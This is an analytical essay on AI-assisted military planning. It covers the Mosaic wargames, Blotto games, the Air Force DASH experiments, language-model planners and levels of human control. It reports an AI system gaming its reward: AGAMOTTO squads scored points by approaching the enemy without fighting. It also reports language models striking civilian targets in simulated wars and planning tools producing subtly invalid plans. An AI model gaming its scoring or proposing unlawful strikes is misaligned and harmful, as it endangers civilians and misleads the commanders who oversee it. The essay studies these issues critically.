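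Two "Blue" teams with forces of roughly equal overall capability played the American side. The Traditional team had the forces that the Pentagon currently plans to buy and made its own plans, as a staff would today. The Mosaic team had a command cell and three planning cells, each of which controlled a third of the small units and used software to generate courses of action. The organisers scripted the enemy's moves in advance, and referees decided whether to change the script in response to the Blue teams' actions. The organisers also assumed that engineers had already solved the four main technical problems: supplying scattered units, keeping them in communication, building the control software and making the uncrewed systems work.

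Clark and colleagues drew up five hypotheses. They found some support for all five, with what they call "significant caveats".

| Hypothesis | Result in the games | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders can come to trust courses of action proposed by software | Players quickly accepted most proposals and were willing to consider unusual ones | The unit data were so simple that players had little to question |
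| A mosaic force is more complex, which degrades enemy decisions | In the third game, the middle half of the Mosaic team's complexity scores lay entirely above the Traditional team's | The games did not measure the effect on enemy decisions |
| Commanders can carry out more actions at once and overwhelm the enemy | The Mosaic team began more actions per turn, though its lead shrank in the third game | The Mosaic team had more people |
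| Commanders decide faster | The Mosaic cells had shorter and more consistent planning times | Only the Mosaic team had planning software |
| Commanders can carry out their strategy better | In the third game, only the Mosaic team reached its objective | The organisers assumed that the new technology worked |

Both teams wanted to attack across the whole region at once. The Traditional team lost several expensive units early and had to attack one thing at a time instead, and it was still hunting missile launchers in the final phase. The Mosaic team reached its objective after two of the three phases. It lost more units, but most were small and uncrewed, and its losses cost less than a third as much as the Traditional team's.

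The complexity result is much weaker. The score was the natural logarithm of the number of ways to link a sensor, a command post and a weapon within one group of units. For example, four sensors, two command posts and five weapons allow 40 combinations, which scores about 3.7. A single ship with one of each allows one combination and scores 0. The formula therefore gives a higher score when large units are split into small ones, whether or not the enemy notices.

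The Mosaic team also differed from the Traditional team in both its forces and its planning tools, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Clark and colleagues suggest that the Traditional team might have planned faster with a modelling tool of its own. In the third game, the gap in the number of actions narrowed without any new software when returning members of the Traditional team gave their subordinates more freedom. To separate the effects of forces and software, the organisers would have needed two more teams, one with conventional forces and the software and one with mosaic forces and an ordinary staff.

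### The Controller

The software in the games was called the Controller. OR/MS Today's *Mosaic wargame series* (2019), an article by the same three people, describes it as "not a true AI" but only a heuristic, a practical shortcut that finds a reasonable answer, though not necessarily the best one. It stood in for a future system so that players could discover what they would want from one.

A player typed in the tasks, with their location, timing, priority and acceptable risk. Units then "bid" for each task according to how well they could do it, much as a ride-hailing company matches drivers to passengers. The designers first tried to formulate the whole problem as an exact optimisation, but quickly gave up and switched to a search that always returned a workable answer.

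The Controller judged groups of units using Lanchester's equations, which predict how quickly two forces wear each other down. It applied them to the player's estimates of the enemy, which could be wrong. It then combined a plan's expected effectiveness and its fit with the player's stated preferences into a single "figure of merit". Players received three courses of action each turn and could easily choose among them by this number.

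So the figure of merit measured effectiveness in battle and obedience to instructions. It gave no credit for leaving the enemy fewer or worse options. The Mosaic wargames are the best-known test of a concept built on optionality, but they did not test software that ranks responses by the options left to the enemy.

The rules also rewarded speed directly. The designers reduced a force's effectiveness according to how long its team took to choose, in some cases by as much as 40%. In a few cases, a larger and better-equipped force lost because of this penalty. There are good reasons to think delay also hurts a force in a real battle, but these games could not show how much, because the designers set the penalty themselves.

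Players trusted the Controller more readily than the designers expected. The designers had prepared contingency plans in case players rebelled against it, but players accepted its recommendations and in some cases credited it with features that the designers knew it did not have. Some of this trust was probably earned, since players could change their orders and watch the proposals change. Some of it came from the rules, because a commander who disliked all three proposals could not write a different plan and had to revise the orders and run the Controller again. When players asked how an unusual group of units was meant to fight, the Controller could not provide an answer.

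### Playing against people

Clark and colleagues used a scripted enemy, which cannot become confused, lose its nerve or depart from its script. They acknowledge that they therefore could not measure how speed and complexity affect enemy commanders, and they recommend a live opponent in future games. They also chose scenarios that were unlikely to escalate into a large war, so the games could not show whether an enemy with fewer options would escalate.

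Other Mosaic games did have live opponents. Jensen and Paschkewitz (2019) describe two series played with officers studying at Marine Corps University. Paschkewitz managed the CSBA study for DARPA, so these are not independent tests. In the first, a Blue force outnumbered five to one had to delay an enemy brigade until help arrived. Blue played six games with a conventional Marine battalion and six with a mosaic force of similar strength that was half uncrewed. In the mosaic games, drones circled and harassed the attackers, who lost key equipment every time and broke up into smaller, poorly connected groups. The article includes no scores for either half of the series, so it is hard to say how much better the mosaic force did.

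The other series fits less well with the idea that more options are better. Teams of two to five officers played 30 one-hour games of urban combat, in which they also managed jamming and their own radio emissions. The extra uncrewed systems and electronic tools tended to overwhelm the teams. Teams that could not handle the variety went back to conventional tactics and lost many soldiers in fights for individual buildings. The teams that did well moved fast, generally along only two routes.

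An option is only useful if somebody has time to consider it. Jensen and Paschkewitz conclude that small units will need software to sort through the options, which again raises the problem that the commander never sees some of them.

### Colonel Blotto

Game theorists have a much older way of studying forces divided among several places, the Colonel Blotto game. Two players simultaneously divide limited resources among several battlefields, and whoever allocates more to a battlefield wins it. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an overview for engineers, traces the game to 1921.

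A small example shows why splitting a force can help. Two sides compete for three islands. Red has two units of strength three, and Blue has six units of strength one. Suppose Red sends its units to different islands, and Blue puts four units on a random island and one on each of the others. Two times out of three, Blue's group of four meets a Red unit and beats it, while a single Blue unit takes the island Red left empty, so Blue wins two islands. Otherwise, the group of four lands on the empty island, and Blue wins only that one. Blue wins about 1.67 islands on average, although both sides have a total strength of six. If Red keeps its units together instead, Blue always wins two.

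In *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game*, a RAND study, Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue (2021) solved larger games of this kind. They found that a mosaic force can exploit an opponent whose units are too large to divide precisely between targets, but that this advantage shrinks as forces grow. This is as one would expect, because a side with a hundred large units can also divide them fairly precisely. If units fail at random, small ones make a force more robust only when resources are scarce.

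The advantage did not shrink when units had different capabilities, as they do in real wars, and each battlefield responded to them differently. This result supports the mosaic concept less strongly than it seems to, because "fractionated" in that part of the analysis means units with fewer capabilities each, not smaller units, as Lamb, Grana and O'Donoughue (2021) explain in a note in the journal version, *The Benefits of Fractionation in Competitive Resource Allocation*. The lasting benefit comes from separating a sensor from a missile launcher, so that a commander can send only the one that a place needs. The paper also calls for games with more realistic targets and weapons. Few researchers have studied mixed resources, according to *Allocation of Heterogeneous Resources in General Lotto Games* (2025).

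Blotto games also show that a commander can gain from being unpredictable, even without additional forces. In *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021) analysed a relative of Blotto in which a commander divides resources among subordinates who fight separate opponents. By randomising the assignment, so that opponents could not be sure how much each subordinate had, the commander could do four times as well as with a fixed assignment. A commander loses this advantage by relying on a program that always recommends the highest-scoring response.

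The most serious difficulty in counting enemy options is that the enemy can add to them. Kovenock (2010) studied a version of Blotto in which players may create new battlefields before they fight. A side that is weak enough does so to stretch the stronger side's forces, but the stronger side never does. An enemy that has lost its launchers in the strait might mine a different harbour. In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009), laboratory players with fewer resources abandoned some battlefields at random and concentrated on the rest, whereas those with more had to cover all of them. A weak player that gives up options this way is not necessarily in trouble.

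### Feints that teach the wrong lesson

Decoys can distort a single recommendation, as plywood launchers did under maximin, but an enemy can do more lasting damage if the software learns from experience. The Hudson Institute warns that if an algorithm builds courses of action without supervision, an adversary could use feints and probes to make it count plans as successful even though they would have failed against a serious opponent.

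In the strait, the enemy might spend a year sending launchers to the shore and withdrawing them whenever anyone jams their radar. The software would learn that jamming makes the enemy withdraw. When the enemy finally meant to stay, the software would confidently recommend jamming, and the launchers would remain. More data of the same kind would make this worse. An intelligence officer might ask why the crews always left so promptly, and a developer could wait to count a success until someone had confirmed it from another source. Both precautions slow the learning, which presumably also helps the enemy.

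Teams in Jensen and Paschkewitz's tournament found that careful electronic decoys did nothing if opponents failed to notice or understand them. A commander's feint reduces the enemy's options only if it changes what the enemy believes. The enemy chooses from the replies it thinks it has, which may include some that the staff left out and omit some that the staff listed.

### A cornered enemy

Schelling explained how having few options can make an opponent more dangerous. In *The Art of Commitment*, he quotes Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a man who carries explosives has only one option, to use them, and the police stay away because they believe he would. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* include reducing one's own freedom of action among the ways to make a threat believable. Armies have done this on purpose. Schelling's example, quoted on the website Athenarium,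 is the Greek general Xenophon, who placed his troops with their backs to an impassable ravine when the Persians were pursuing them. His men could not run away, so the Persians had to decide whether they wanted a battle.

The danger can arise before any shooting. Clark and colleagues warn that foreign leaders, who are used to seeing American forces in large, familiar formations, might interpret a scattered and confusing deployment as preparation for an attack or a sign of weakness, and strike first. Confusing an enemy is useful in a battle but may be a mistake while the enemy is still deciding whether to start one. Clark and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some conventional units among the forces that face adversaries every day.

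One reply is that mosaic warfare does not have to leave an enemy cornered. In the third wargame, both Blue teams wanted to press the enemy's leaders to look for a way out of the conflict, and CSBA hopes that complexity could deter an attack altogether. This reply is good if the commander keeps the way out open. Suppose the commander in the strait jams the radar and also promises not to attack launchers that drive away, which raises the value of withdrawing from 50 to 60 for the enemy. The enemy now does best by withdrawing, and the commander's payoff rises from 60 to 70. A program that ranks responses by how little they leave the enemy would never suggest this promise, because it improves one of the enemy's options.

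The same promise would be worth even more after an air strike, because a withdrawal would then give the commander 100. But it would have to raise the value of withdrawing for the enemy from 10 to more than 45, and crews who have just been bombed have little reason to believe it. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* argues that bargaining depends on making the other side prefer an outcome that one can accept. This is easier if the promise is made before the strike.

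Another reply is that a strong enough force doesn't need the enemy's cooperation. Schelling agrees that a country can take some things by strength alone, but adds that how much strength is enough depends on the opponent. The staff could delete the column in which the enemy fires only if the strike destroyed every launcher. An enemy that cannot win can also make victory a heavier burden for the winner. In a passage quoted in the Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling says Germany, Italy and Japan could do this near the end of the Second World War, so negotiated terms had value even for the winners. According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), North Vietnam did it more successfully, making the burden of victory greater than the United States was willing to bear.

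Clark acknowledged a limit to this concept in 2021. When a government's survival is at stake, he wrote, its leaders are more likely to turn to attrition, wearing the other side down by destroying its forces, and the toughness and firepower of individual units could then matter as much as decisions do. A few weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he and Patt described the Russian build-up as an excellent case of an optionality advantage, because Russia could strike at Kyiv from Belarus if Western weapons made an attack in the east harder. Russia tried to take Kyiv and failed, and a long war of attrition followed. The Kremlin had more options than the Ukrainian government, as Clark and Patt said, but this did not stop Ukraine from continuing to fight.

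## Courses of action written by language models and other learned systems

The Controller in the Mosaic wargames could only combine units that its designers had described to it in numbers. A planner built on a language model can also read a commander's written guidance and draft a course of action that nobody has listed beforehand. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists eight US military programmes and contracts for decision support, six of which explicitly involve language models. In one of these, Thunderforge, a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft is building software that drafts operations plans and plays out courses of action against a simulated enemy. The Pentagon plans to use it first in its Indo-Pacific and European commands.

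Goecks and Waytowich, two US Army researchers, described an early planner of this kind, COA-GPT, in 2024. An officer gave it the mission as text and images and could then comment on its drafts in plain language. They tested it in a military version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. The game let them score plans quickly, but a plan that wins there may fail in a war because of factors the game leaves out.

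### From a briefing to a checked plan

Suppose a Navy ship loses power and drifts towards a hostile coast, and a commander has to protect it until a tug arrives. The planner needs data on positions, fuel, weapons and weather, as well as the commander's intent, a short written statement of what the operation should achieve and which risks are acceptable. The data usually come from several sources that do not match. One spreadsheet may give ranges in nautical miles and another in kilometres, or two lists may use different names for the same aircraft. Developers have to reconcile these differences before a model can use the data reliably.

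Software combines the data and the guidance into a prompt, the text a language model responds to. The model writes its draft piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. It might propose that two fighters patrol between the ship and the coast, a tanker keep them fuelled, and another aircraft jam the coastal radar. Developers can have the model fill in a fixed form, with a unit, a task, a place and a time on each line, so ordinary programs can read the plan.

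Those programs then check the draft. They can calculate whether the fighters have enough fuel, whether the plan uses one aircraft in two places at once, and whether a route crosses a border that the commander has closed. A simulator can also test the plan against an assumed enemy. When a check fails, the program can send the error back and ask for a new draft. A scoring rule then ranks the plans that pass. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that in one US Air Force experiment, two companies' tools ranked each recommendation by the situation and the commander's intent.

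A language model can suggest a tug even if nobody has coded tugs, but it can also suggest an aircraft that does not exist. A search program such as RAID can do neither, because it chooses among moves that its designers have coded. A language model can also use information that RAID had to ignore, such as the patrol boat captain's remark about nervous launcher crews, though officers will find it hard to tell how much the remark affected its suggestion.

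Search software and language models make different mistakes. A search usually goes wrong because of its inputs or its limited look-ahead, and a developer can check both. A language model may invent a fact, overlook a limit stated clearly in the briefing, or give a different plan when an officer asks the same question twice. It may also favour the kinds of plan common in its training material, so ten drafts can be small variations on one idea. Rule-based checks help with many of these mistakes, but only if somebody has written a rule for them.

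### The DASH experiments in 2025

The US Air Force has run the best-known public tests of such tools. In each two-week round of its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) in Las Vegas, companies and a military coding team write software for battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to tasks. Some of the tools apparently used language models, but the Air Force's public accounts don't explain how each one worked. The officers who run the programme reported most of the results.

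In April 2025, five teams built tools for a step that the Air Force calls "perceive actionable entity". Given something on the battlefield, the tools propose actions towards it that are possible, permissible and desirable. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* gives the examples of striking an enemy unit and refuelling a friendly one. American and Canadian battle managers played one scenario without software and then a similar one with it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that decisions took a seventh of the time and that the tools produced three times as many valid solutions, with about as many errors as humans made. Because the software always came second, practice may account for some of the gain. The organisers of the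 RAID tests had avoided this problem 20 years earlier by varying the order of runs with and without software.

DASH-2, an Air Force experiment in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. In the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), officials said that the tools took less than ten seconds, produced 30 times more options than people working alone and were about as accurate. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem. In practice the commander would look at the top few, so the ranking matters more as the number of options grows.

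According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude (a person, not the AI model) said that the AI tools wrote ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human staff wrote three in about 16 minutes. But some of the tools' plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

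Breaking Defense calculated from the general's figures that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Collins relays an earlier Air Force figure of 16 times. Neither includes the time people need to find the bad plans. If an experienced officer needed two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three. The officer with software would still have a checked plan every two minutes instead of a plan every five, but that is less than three times faster. Software that wrote fewer and better plans might save more time.

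One tool's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time, and officials said that a single change to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. This is plausible, since one missing rule about cloud cover can spoil many plans, but officials made the estimate after seeing the errors. Only testing on new problems could reveal how many other rules were missing. General Claude said that developers could not build in all the checks in two weeks and that a real system would take longer.

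### 97% against 48%

In the third round, in September 2025, seven teams built tools to generate complete courses of action, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems included planning an air strike, finding new bases for aircraft whose home airfield was damaged, investigating an odd electromagnetic signal and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software generated courses of action in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's courses of action viable, compared with 48% of the humans'.

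Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* why people found the test hard. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems. Most participants knew air operations, but had one hour to solve problems that also involved other kinds of forces. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. Real performance data are classified, so the participants had to use unclassified approximations that were new to them. The organisers also kept them under stress, which does not affect software. The people and the AI tools received the same 20 or so pages of documents, but people forgot or misremembered details, and the best tools did not.

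The Air Force had found people and software about equally accurate in the two earlier rounds. The tasks were different, but the gap in DASH-3 may be due as much to the test being harder for people as to the software being better. The experiment is still decent evidence that software can help a staff facing unfamiliar weapons, too many documents and too little time, as may well happen in a new war. It provides little evidence about experienced planners working on problems they know.

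The winning tool also benefited from a lot of work by its developers, who had put all the data into one consistent form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages into something the algorithm could use. A fairer comparison would give the operators the same cleaned data in a searchable form and count the hours spent cleaning them. In a war, the data would change whenever a unit lost aircraft or ran short of missiles, so somebody would have to keep cleaning them.

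Another difficulty is that the Air Force compared its best tool with typical human performance. If all seven tools produced viable plans 85% of the time and each wrote 30 plans, the best would score about 93% on average by luck. Luck cannot explain the gap of 49 percentage points between the best tool and the humans, but a commander who bought one of the other tools should not expect 97% of its plans to be viable.

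Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes invent. General Claude had described a different error in DASH-2, where the software left something out. DASH-3 was a poor test of whether developers had fixed this error, because the simulation could not fully include weather. Organisers announced its effects themselves, for example by closing an airfield. A tool could therefore do very well in DASH-3 and still recommend an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day.

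"Viable" is also a low standard. In the strait, rerouting ships, jamming the radar and striking the launchers could all be viable, and the commander would still have to choose. Ohlund wants software to explore many courses of action so that a commander can carry out some and keep the others available, which resembles Clark's optionality advantage. The published results count only the commander's options, leaving out how each plan would affect the enemy's options and what the enemy would probably do next.

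### Joining the tools together

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. In May 2026, at an event called MASH, the Air Force tried joining three of these steps, using a different company's tool for each. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley (2026) writes that the first tool recommends what to do about a target, the second ranks the weapons or other means for doing it, and the third adds the supporting aircraft and other help that each option needs.

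Errors can add up along such a chain. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the final plan is sound 91% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, as that one DASH-2 tool was, the plan is sound 34% of the time. With 13 steps at 97% each, it is sound 67% of the time. A person could check the output between steps, but every check uses some of the time the software saves. The chain can also lose good options early, because later tools cannot support an action that the first one never recommended.

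One captain said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task a week earlier and could now finish five or six in that time. This is encouraging, but he had also had a week of practice. The operators were also the evaluators, and the developers sat behind them and changed the software in response to their comments. This helps to improve the software but makes the evaluation less reliable, because the evaluators helped to shape what they were judging. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that the data analysis was still under way, with early signs of much faster decisions.

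Another DASH round followed in July 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026), military and industry teams again built tools to recommend actions against targets and write courses of action. A member of the Space Force led the crew, and researchers measured the operators' workload. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that the organisers want to move successful tools to classified networks. There, the Air Force could test them with real weapons data, which the 2025 rounds lacked.

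### AGAMOTTO: learning to approach the enemy

Some learned planners use reinforcement learning instead of a language model. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulated world, receives points for the results, and gradually learns to prefer the actions that earn more. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026), a paper from the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point, describes an attempt to use this method for small units. A squad leader would mark the mission on the mapping software that soldiers already carry, and a simulator would look for a good way to accomplish it.

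One of AGAMOTTO's two uses is to play back a plan that the leader has already made. This worked in early tests, in which a simulated squad followed the leader's route through a model of Razish, a mock village at the Army's training centre in California. The simulated soldiers cannot take cover in buildings, send scouts ahead or call for artillery, but a leader could still use the playback to estimate how long a march will take and at what distance the shooting might start.

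AGAMOTTO can also generate a plan, but it did so badly when Corbett tested it. He gave the program a simple task, to destroy an enemy squad of about ten soldiers, and allowed six hours on a computer that costs $4,000 to $5,000. He trained five versions with slightly different settings.

| Training version | Average points | Enemies killed per run | Own losses per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
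| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter learning horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No points for individual deaths | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

All five finished in under four hours, but none learned to destroy the enemy. The three highest-scoring versions killed nobody and lost nobody. Corbett concludes that the program probably settled too early on behaviour that was better than its close alternatives but far from the best.

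The points he awarded may explain this. Killing an enemy earned 0.45 points and destroying the whole enemy squad earned 5 more, so a squad could earn at most 9.5 points by defeating ten soldiers. Each decision that brought the squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002 points, and each one that took it farther away lost 0.0008. A run could last 5,000 steps, so a squad could earn up to 10 points by approaching, and could gain points even by walking back and forth. Squads that killed nobody had no other large source of points. They apparently learned to keep approaching without fighting, which earned almost as many points as winning and carried no risk. This repeats the earlier problem with scoring rules, since the program scored well but failed at the task.

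Corbett thinks that reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to produce plans quickly enough. He proposes having the program imitate the leader's own plan and then improve it, but has not yet tested this. Starting from the leader's plan should save time because the program would not begin by wandering at random. But it would also make the program less likely to find something the leader has not considered, which is one of the main reasons to want such software.

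### What models choose in simulated wars

A workable plan can still be unlawful or turn a small conflict into a large one. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues studied escalation by having language models play the governments of eight invented nations. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Drinkall adapted their simulation to study which targets models choose.

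In Drinkall's version, one model plays all six nations for 14 turns. The nations have no real names, and the crisis begins in the air over the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each turn, every nation picks up to three actions from a list of 30, such as sending a message, signalling restraint or striking a target. Five of the strikes hit military targets, five hit civilian ones such as a hospital or refugee camp, and five hit targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power stations. Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 with each of three publicly available models.

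| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Strikes on civilian targets per run | Strikes on dual-use targets per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

All three models violated the principle of distinction, the duty to attack only military targets. A run allows up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in only about one action in 70. An officer who looked at a few of its recommendations would probably see no civilian targets. Drinkall found that region had no significant effect on the number of civilian strikes.

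Runs that included any strikes on civilians averaged about five with LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and between four and five with GPT-4o. The models seem to differ mainly in how often a run includes such strikes, and much less in how many it then includes. This conclusion is tentative because only five Gemini-2.5 runs included any. If it holds, a staff should treat the first recommendation to attack civilians as a reason to stop using the software, even if a person rejects the recommendation.

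The harm also grew with time. Drinkall assigned each civilian and dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three historical attacks of the same kind. The figures run from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average rose from 16.5 per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These figures are useful only for comparison, since real deaths depend on the time of day, any warnings and other factors. But they suggest that a single question is not enough to test software that staffs will use for days.

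These rates may not apply to a real headquarters. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, as Drinkall acknowledges. The models acted as governments, with no staff or lawyer to object. Drinkall had no human players for comparison, so the study cannot show whether officers would have done better with the same list. A planning program can also remove refugee camps and hospitals from its options before scoring them, since it can easily recognise these labels.

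Dual-use targets are harder to deal with. All three models attacked them about 15 to 17 times per run, with no significant difference between models. Whether a strike on a power station is lawful depends on what the station supplies at the time and how many civilians would suffer, so a label on a list cannot settle it. Removing all dual-use targets would also remove some lawful and useful ones. A person would have to judge each case, and a planner that keeps proposing such strikes could give that person far more cases than they have time to consider.

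### Do results on older models still hold?

Newer models have since replaced all the models in these two studies. Older tests of skill tend to underestimate what current systems can do. Teams wrote the DASH tools in two weeks with 2025 technology, so developers with more time and newer models can probably do better, and a low score from 2025 is weak evidence of what software can't do.

Tests of a model's conduct can become outdated because newer models may follow legal limits more reliably, or may pursue an objective more persistently and find more ways around those limits. Drinkall argues that the tendencies seen in the experiment could survive in military versions because developers find it hard to remove what a model has learned. This is plausible but uncertain, because three models available at the same time differed almost fourfold in how often they attacked civilians. One model's results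 are therefore a poor guide to how another will behave, whether the other is newer or comes from a different company.

Scale AI already sells Defense Llama, a model for military planning. The company built it by further training Meta's Llama 3, a close relative of the model that did worst in Drinkall's test. Nobody can tell from that test whether the extra training made Defense Llama more careful or less.

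A military buyer could settle the question by running the same test on the exact version it intends to use, with its own instructions and checks in place, and repeating it after every update. It should also have officers play the same scenarios. Thirty runs would be too few, because a model that never attacked a civilian target in 30 runs could still do so in nearly one run in ten. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a hundred, the buyer would need about 300 runs with no such attack.

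## The line between advice and automation

An armed force that buys a planning program must decide how much the program may do on its own between proposing an attack and launching a missile. With *advice*, a program used in the strait ranks an air strike first for the commander, and people then plan the strike, pick the aircraft and send the orders. With *approval of each action*, the program prepares the attack on a particular launcher and waits for a person to authorise it. With *supervision and a veto*, it starts the attack itself, and a person watching can stop it. With *full automation*, it attacks without authorisation or supervision.

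The usual terms for levels of human control, as in The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, are "human in the loop" for approval, "human on the loop" for supervision with a veto, and "human out of the loop" for full automation. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), a mathematical study of decisions shared by people and machines, an engagement with a human in the loop proceeds only if the human authorises it. With a human on the loop, it proceeds unless the human intervenes, so the system would keep firing even if the operator fainted.

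Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the word "loop". In control engineering, a sensor, a controller and a motor form a circuit, and an engineer can put a person into it. In everyday speech, being "in the loop" only means being kept informed. An officer who receives a copy of every strike order is in the loop in the everyday sense but has no control over the strikes. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean advertising a person in the loop who has no evident effect on the decisions.

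### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. According to a book chapter on O'Reilly's website, Sheridan and Verplank proposed the scale to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and never intended it as guidance for designers. The table applies a common summary of the scale to the strait.

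| Level | What the computer does | In the strait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Officers work out the responses themselves |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists every response |
| 3 | Narrows the choice to a few | Shows the top three |
| 4 | Suggests one | Shows only "Strike" |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if a person approves | Sends the strike order after an officer approves it |
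| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | Sends the order after 60 seconds unless an officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Sends the order and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Reports the order if an officer asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to | Reports some orders |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Runs the defence of the strait alone |

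Levels 2 to 4 are advice, level 5 is approval, level 6 is a veto, and levels 7 to 10 are full automation. Most public argument concerns the move from level 4 to level 5, where the computer begins to act, but in a headquarters that move may save only some typing. The move from level 3 to level 4 takes away the commander's chance to compare responses, even though the software still only advises. Large numbers of options push a headquarters towards levels 3 and 4, because level 2 is hardly usable when a tool produces 300 options per problem, as two tools did in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment.

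A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the computer does. Sheridan and two colleagues later divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A headquarters could automate the first two almost completely and still have people choose the action. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman goes further and rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. A program that simulates 500 battles overnight is highly automated, yet an officer who can change its assumptions and run it again has a great deal of control. Conversely, a sea mine contains very little computing, but nobody controls it once it is in the water.

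Another approach is to classify the decisions instead of the machines. *Decision Support Systems* (2010), a paper that draws on NATO guidance, assigns simple and pre-planned decisions to software and leaves complex ones to the commander. This works for planning a tanker aircraft's route. It works less well for choosing a weapon to use against a launcher. That decision can look simple, and if a school bus is parked beside the launcher, a person has to notice it before anyone can reclassify the decision as complex.

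### "The system only advises, so a human decides"

Officials and vendors often answer worries about automation with this sentence. Written out in full, it has three premises:

1. The software only produces recommendations.
2. Nothing happens until a person approves a recommendation.
3. Whoever approves an action decides on it.

Many decision support products only make recommendations, but recommendations have more influence than "only" suggests. Besides filtering the options, a program may determine whether an unknown vehicle appears on the screen as "truck" or "possible launcher". Both functions affect what people do next, even though neither uses force.

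The second premise is true only up to level 5, and it can be false even at those levels. Suppose the commander approves "strike the launchers", and the software then assigns an aircraft to each of six launchers and sends six orders. A person approved the response, but nobody decided whether to engage the fourth launcher, which may have moved next to a house in the meantime. To satisfy the premise, a person must approve each of the six strikes.

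The third premise is the weakest. An officer who approves 400 proposals in a row without looking at the screen has approved 400 actions, but the same strikes would have happened if the system had approved every proposal automatically. The officer is still responsible for them, but people are often responsible for things they did not decide, as a ship's captain is for a collision that happened while he was asleep.

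A better reply is that commanders have always approved plans they could not check in detail. A general who signs an order for 10,000 soldiers has not verified the fuel figures, and nobody concludes that the staff made the decision. So requiring a person to check everything would be unreasonable. But the general can ask the staff why they rejected the northern route and send them back to work on it. Unlike the officer with the 400 approvals, he has some chance of rejecting a bad plan.

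Some institutions also benefit from the third premise. Wilson and colleagues point out that European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation only when a decision is based solely on automated processing. An organisation can therefore avoid this duty to explain by adding a nominal human reviewer. An army that has a clerk press an approve button might similarly avoid accountability for who chose the target.

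### Four conditions for a decision

An approval should count as a decision only if it meets four conditions:

- **Enough information.** The reviewer can see evidence that would reveal the mistakes the software actually makes, and some of that evidence comes from another source.
- **Enough time.** The reviewer has time to look at that evidence and think about it.
- **A real alternative.** The reviewer could choose something else, including doing nothing, and knows roughly what would follow.
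- **Authority to refuse without penalty.** A refusal costs the reviewer nothing, either officially or in practice.

An approval that meets all four conditions can still be a bad decision, because the conditions show only that the reviewer's judgement could have changed the outcome.

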